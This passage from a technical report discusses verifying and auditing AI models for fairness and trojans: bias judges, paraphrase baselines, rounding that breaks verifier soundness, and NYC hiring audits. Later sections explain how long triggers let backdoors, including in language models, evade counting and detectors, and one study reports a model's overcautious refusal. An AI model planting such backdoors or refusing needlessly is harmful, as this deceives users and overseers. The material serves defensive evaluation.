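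A new application to driving shows that what an interval measures depends on how a violation is defined. Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated road scenes to Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both pictures and text, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. With 200 draws per condition, the intervals for the rate of correct answers were 78–88% in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. The researchers describe the errors in rain as unsafe, but in the example they print, the model advises against turning because of poor visibility, which they call overcautious. The interval for rain may be correct, but it measures needless caution more than danger.

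The estimates also depend on the settings for generating text. In a privacy test, sampling one answer per prompt at the usual settings put the rate at which Qwen3 4B withholds a private email address at an estimated 94–99%. A verifier that bounds the total probability of all possible answers, including those that the usual settings make less likely or exclude, gave a lower average range of 52–76%. This lower range is more relevant if someone might change the settings.

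### A judge that misses half the bias

Bias in a text is a matter of judgement, unlike the violations in the earlier sections, which a computer could check exactly by comparing two labels. For the profession sentences, Chaudhary and colleagues used a classifier that rates how favourably a text describes a person. It flags a pair of answers if the two ratings differ enough or if either text is hostile enough.

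Three people rated each of 490 pairs to test this judge, which matched their majority view on 76% of the pairs. The majority saw bias in 93% of the pairs the judge flagged as biased, but the judge flagged only 50% of the pairs the majority considered biased. These figures imply that the majority saw bias in about 45% of all pairs, while the judge flagged only 24%.

Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the true rates of unbiased answers are probably lower than their bounds. They also suggest that combining many draws often smooths out the judge's errors. This is true of random errors that cancel out, but a judge that misses half of the biased answers in 50 draws will miss about half of them in 50,000, so the extra draws only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

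Correcting for these errors is difficult because their rates vary. The figures above imply that the judge flags about 50% of biased pairs and 3% of unbiased ones. At those rates it could flag at most about half of all pairs, but it flagged 58–78% of Mistral's results under the mixture. It must therefore catch more of the bias there, perhaps because Mistral's answers were more blatant. A sound correction would need a separate set of human ratings for each model and each kind of prompt.

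The judge for racial stereotypes has a different weakness. It searches for phrases such as "I agree" and reports bias if the model accepts a stereotype for one group but not the other, so a model that accepts the stereotype for both groups counts as unbiased.

This judge can also report bias in a model that ignores race. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 10% of the time, whichever group the statement names. Two separate answers will differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of draws, and the judge will mark each of these draws as biased. If the model agrees with probability a, the share is 2a(1 − a) for two groups and 3a(1 − a) for three.

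Under the noise prefix, the judge found bias in 27–54% of Mistral's results with two racial groups. If chance were the only cause, adding a third group should raise this to 40–81%. The study reports 54–80%, which is within that range. Mistral may still treat the groups differently, but these figures cannot show that it does. A simple control would be to name the same group in both prompts and count how often the judge still reports bias.

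### How much any rewording would change

Naming the same group twice would show how much the answers vary by chance, but a model may also react to any change in wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in DeepSeek-R1 using 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed it in 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, which is well within chance.

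A fair comparison requires rewordings of similar size. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60% of the tokens, it changed 14% of its answers. In their main tests, they therefore matched the number of tokens each paraphrase changed to the number affected by the change of interest.

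An earlier study had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. A replication used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care, and four kinds of change: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. Measuring the effect in five ways for each model gave 120 tests. Only five showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, all for colourful language in the smaller model.

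Repeating the same prompt was an inadequate control. In 14 of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, the change affected answers more than they varied when the same prompt was repeated, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly larger than that of paraphrasing.

The same method can detect a real effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping gender changed the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. Yang and colleagues found a subtler effect when they asked Qwen3 32B whether the subjects of 4,472 biographies were professors or nurses. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 38%. But the model was usually so confident that its answer rarely changed. Gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases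 did.

The negative results are weaker evidence than they may seem. With 100 descriptions and about 10% of answers changing, the rate of changed answers would have to be roughly 11 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases to count as significant. More sensitive measures, based on the model's probabilities, also showed no gender effect, but a small one could still exist. Yang and colleagues also note that a paraphrase can alter the meaning of a medical description, which makes the baseline too high. On a set of 70 decisions about people, such as who should receive some benefit, none of 14 demographic comparisons was significant, although one raw effect was large enough to raise a 50% probability to 73%.

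Equal rates of change can also hide discrimination. Paraphrases and gender swaps may change answers equally often, even if paraphrases change them in both directions and gender swaps nearly always make women's treatment worse. A bias certificate could report each direction separately, as the income study did, and include an interval for matched paraphrases.

Individual fairness, as a yes-or-no property, does not depend on why the model's answer changed. If changing the patient's gender in the prompt changes the advice, the model has treated the patient differently, even if adding a comma would have had the same effect. But the remedy depends on how often neutral rewording changes the advice. If any rewording does, the developer has to make the model more consistent in general, because training aimed only at gender would leave most of the problem in place.

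Adding a baseline to a certificate greatly increases the number of draws needed. Many closed models do not provide access to the probabilities that the more sensitive measures require, so an auditor has to count changed answers. To tell a rate of 14.9% from one of 14.1% with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 15,000 questions, each asked in its original form, with the group changed, and as a matched paraphrase.

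## From the checked network to the one that runs

A sampled certificate comes from running a model, so it reflects the software and hardware that produced the answers. Proofs and formula-based counts come from a mathematical description of the network, and the program in use may behave differently. Even if the program matches the description, the share of all possible inputs on which the network is unfair or obeys a trigger can be a poor guide to how often it does so on inputs from real applicants or attackers.

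### Rounding on real hardware

Most proofs treat a network's weights and totals as exact real numbers. Computers usually store them in *floating point*, a format that keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the total. In the common 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer starts with the first two numbers, and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

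Many verifiers allow for rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such bounds may not contain the result that a deployed network computes. They also tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran β-CROWN in three settings, for ten configurations in all.

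The tests used a digit classifier altered to work normally on some computer setups and misclassify nearly everything on others. One version labelled 98.11% of test pictures correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another labelled 98.11% correctly on a graphics processor when it handled ten pictures at a time, but 0.11% on the same processor and software when it handled them one by one.

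A verifier passed if it refused to certify any of 100 test pictures.

| What sets off the errors | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Different precision | 0 of 10 |
| Different order of additions, easy version | 10 of 10 |
| Different order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Different order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder version to luck, such as some verifiers happening to calculate wider bounds than others. The hardest version is weaker evidence of a practical problem because it behaved normally on all eight setups they tried. The precision failures matter more because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both in everyday use.

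An attacker who knew about the problem built these networks. In an ordinary network, rounding can change a decision only if the output is very close to the cut-off. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a sum, whatever order the numbers are added in. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error from adding 100 numbers whose absolute values total 100 is at most about 0.0006. In the toy hiring network, every applicant with an interview score of 4 or 5 has an output of at least 1.00, so rounding could not affect the proof for those 12 pairs.

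A verifier could therefore require a block's outputs to clear the cut-off by more than the largest possible rounding error before certifying it. This would probably lower the certified fraction only slightly for ordinary networks. The verifier should also reject the altered networks, because their behaviour depends on rounding. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the exact range of possible outputs is computationally hard, but the margin requires only an upper limit on the error.

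Another solution is to fix the order and precision of every operation in the deployed system and have the verifier follow them exactly. Whole-number arithmetic largely avoids the problem, since sums of whole numbers are exact in any order unless they exceed what the format can hold. This is an advantage of counting methods for binarized and quantized networks.

The software that compiles a network for a particular chip can also make it diverge from its source definition, as *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) points out.

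### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

Verifiers can also be wrong because of ordinary bugs. Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues list incorrect main-track results for eight of them. These include cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect result or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|
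| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 3,164 | 1 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate is an early, unfinished tool. The judges accepted no counterexamples from it, so most of its 955 errors were probably missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs of safety. NeuralSAT is more mature and finished fourth, but about one in 29 of its answers was wrong or lacked a counterexample.

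The true number of false proofs may be higher. The organizers usually don't know the correct answer, so they count a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If every tool misses the counterexample, the false proof earns full points. Two of the benchmarks could help expose such errors. One includes problems with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find, and the other consists of 100 logic problems with known answers, half of them satisfiable. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers for scoring in future competitions.

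Rounding also complicates judging. In earlier years, the judges accepted counterexamples that broke the rules of the problem by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property that another refuted, and both could be right under the scoring rules. In 2026, the judges ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. If the output missed the required limit by at most 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the judges did not use the counterexample to penalize other tools' proofs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still differ on another system.

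Errors of this kind matter especially for region-by-region proofs, which combine many separate verdicts. A single false proof for a large block could make the certified fraction too high. A simple safeguard is to draw random inputs from the certified blocks and run the deployed network on them. If 300 draws contain no violation, with 95% confidence at most 1% of the certified space violates the property. This test can reveal widespread errors from bugs, rounding or compilation, but not rare ones.

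Certificates that a separate program can check, like those for approximate counts, protect better against bugs. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring such certificates for proofs of safety.

### A binarized copy is a different network

NPAQ can count only for binarized networks, so someone with an ordinary network might be tempted to binarize a copy and count its violations instead. The result could be badly wrong for the original. Suppose a neuron in the original outputs 1 when

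0.9x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₃ ≥ 0.5.

Its output always equals x₁, because the other two inputs together contribute at most 0.4. If the copy has three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, it is the majority neuron from the earlier example.

Both neurons output 1 on four of the eight inputs, and they disagree only on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). But if x₁ is the protected attribute, the original changes its decision in all four pairs of inputs that differ only in x₁, and the copy does so in only two, so a count on the copy would miss half of the original's unfair pairs.

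If two networks disagree on a share d of inputs, their shares of unfair pairs can differ by up to 2d, because each disagreement can affect a different pair. Here d is 25%, and the shares differ by the maximum of 50 percentage points. Sampling could estimate d for a larger network, but anyone who can run the original on random inputs can estimate its share of unfair pairs directly. NPAQ's figures are therefore useful mainly when the binarized network itself is in use.

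### Triggers too rare to affect a count

An attacker can use a long trigger to make a trojan almost undetectable by counting. A trigger that fixes k input bits appears in a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of uniformly random inputs. The table shows how many random inputs a defender would have to draw for a 95% chance that at least one contains the trigger.

| Fixed bits | Share of inputs with the trigger | Random inputs needed | Time at a billion per second |
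|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 47 | under a microsecond |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 3.1 million | 3 milliseconds |
| 40 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.3 × 10¹² | 55 minutes |
| 64 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1,750 years |

Text triggers become rare even faster. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences. A random prompt of 2,000 tokens has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² of containing a particular sequence.

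The trojan may still work every time the trigger is present. Suppose a clean network gives the target label to 10% of all inputs, and an attacker adds a 64-bit trigger that never fails. If nothing else changes, the share rises by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ percentage points. No approximate counter with a practical tolerance could detect this increase. An exact count could, but only if the defender also had an exact count for the clean network.

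The 2019 trojan queries avoided this problem by counting only pictures that contained the trigger, which requires knowing what the trigger is. A defender with a clean copy of the network could instead count the inputs that the two networks label differently. With a multiplicative guarantee, even one such input among 2¹⁰⁰ would produce a count above zero. But an attacker who retrains the network will usually change many other outputs too, and the trigger would account for only a tiny part of the count.

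Weighting inputs by how often they occur in ordinary use does not solve the problem. Ordinary users almost never enter a long secret trigger, so a trojan that succeeds every time an attacker uses it would still succeed on almost 0% of ordinary inputs. To guard against this threat, the defender needs to know whether any effective trigger exists. Pham and Sun's method is designed to determine this for small patches.

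Some backdoors may be impossible to detect by any method. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) considers networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs from a limited range. It proves that the trainer of such a network can plant a backdoor that leaves it statistically almost identical to an honestly trained one, and that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently exploit the backdoor. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs, but it does not force a chosen label. Since a count depends only on the network, even an exact count could not reliably reveal such a backdoor. The theorem does not cover networks that train their first layer, as most image classifiers do.

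### What trojan detectors can find

TrojAI, the US government programme that was the source of the false-alarm figures for clean networks, tested whether detectors could find trojans without being given the trigger. In each round, a test team trained clean and trojaned networks, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. The test team ran these programs offline on networks the researchers had never seen.

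According to Reese and colleagues, the teams mainly used two approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights. It is fast but becomes less effective as networks grow. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input pattern that produces the attacker's output. It takes more computation but was arguably more successful, especially for larger models.

The main measure was the *AUC*, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned network higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best results for trigger inversion in 17 rounds.

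| Task | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Finding objects in images | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Analysing text | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Playing a simple game | 2 | 1.00 |
| Detecting cyber threats | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These results are probably better than average, because they come from rounds in which Reese and colleagues considered trigger inversion successful.

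Detection would also be harder in practice because trojans are presumably much less common than in the tests. In one collection of image classifiers, 144 of 288 networks had a trojan. Suppose that one downloaded network in 1,000 has a trojan, and that a detector catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 7% of clean networks. The detector would raise about 71 alarms per 1,000 networks, about 70 of them false.

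Many detectors worked poorly on networks from other rounds. The test team ran detectors from three rounds of image classification on the networks from all three, and one team's detector did well on its own round but poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of networks with each round. The detectors were also sensitive to details such as how long a network had trained and how quickly its weights had changed during training.

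An AUC therefore depends on the networks in the test, just as an attack success rate depends on the test pictures. The AUC gives no guarantee for a new kind of trojan.

Trojans that work less reliably can be harder to find. In the language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time, and four teams achieved a perfect AUC. The test team later tried the detectors on 12 models whose triggers all fell below that level. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. But twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier test on question answering, weaker trojans lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, even though most of them had a success score between 0.1 and 0.4.

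A weak trigger can still be useful to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97%.

Another option is to monitor the network while it runs. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of 40 language models to recognize when a prompt had set off a trojan. The median AUC was 0.993 when they used the best layer for each trojan. But they trained each classifier on prompts containing the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't know. The classifiers were also less accurate when the attacker's text could appear anywhere after the trigger than when it followed immediately.

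Removing a trojan is difficult too. In a test on image classifiers, the best of three methods reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean pictures at 96%. Removing some of the weights left the attack success rate at 24% and lowered accuracy to 71%. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved.

TrojAI's detectors can handle far larger networks than the counting methods can, including language models with seven billion parameters. But the programme did not cover larger language models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, which can take actions on their own.

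### Audits of hiring tools in use

The alternative to analysing a network for fairness is to check the decisions it has already made. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces, requires such checks for automated hiring and promotion tools. Under the rules in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify job candidates or employees.

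The audit has to calculate the *selection rate* for each sex and race or ethnicity category, according to American Legal Publishing's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, an online copy of the rule. It must also calculate an *impact ratio* for each category:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category.

For tools that score people, the audit can use scoring rates instead. The impact ratio measures demographic parity. Because it divides by the highest rate, it is sensitive to bias against any group, unlike the women-to-men ratio. The auditor must be independent. The definitions from American Legal Publishing exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

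The law sets no minimum for the ratio. According to Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits*, practitioners often apply the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *four-fifths rule*, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

Suppose a tool advances 300 of 600 men and 160 of 400 women. The rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. This ratio reflects effects that a verifier might miss, such as errors in the applicants' data, the employer's choice of cut-off, and rounding on the employer's computer. Calculating it doesn't require a population model, because the applicants are the population being measured.

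The ratio is exact for those 1,000 decisions but much less certain as a forecast for similar applicants. A 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.92, so the tool could be well below or well above the four-fifths threshold. The forecast also becomes less reliable if the employer updates the tool or attracts different applicants. A proof for one version of a network does not cover the next version either, but it can cover people who have not yet applied.

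Small groups are especially hard to audit. Among 1,000 applicants, a group that makes up 2% has only 20 members. If the tool advances eight of them and the highest selection rate is 50%, the impact ratio is 0.8. If it advances seven, the ratio falls to 0.7. According to the law firm Seyfarth, auditors may omit the impact ratio for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but must still report those groups' sizes and selection rates. A verifier can calculate rates for a small group as precisely as for a large one if the population model describes the small group accurately.

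An impact ratio also does not show why the rates differ. The tool may use sex or a feature linked to it, or the applicants may differ in relevant qualifications. If the tool takes sex as an input, an auditor could change that field in each of the 1,000 records, run the tool again and count the decisions that change. This would measure individual fairness for real applicants on the system in use, but it would have the same problem with linked features as NPAQ's income queries.

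Audits can help only if employers carry them out, and enforcement of the law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 cases of potential non-compliance, while DCWP had found one.

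The Comptroller's office added, in a statement reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. In those cases, applicants often do not know that a tool has screened them. The published ratios come only from employers that disclosed their tools, so these ratios may not be typical of hiring software in the city.
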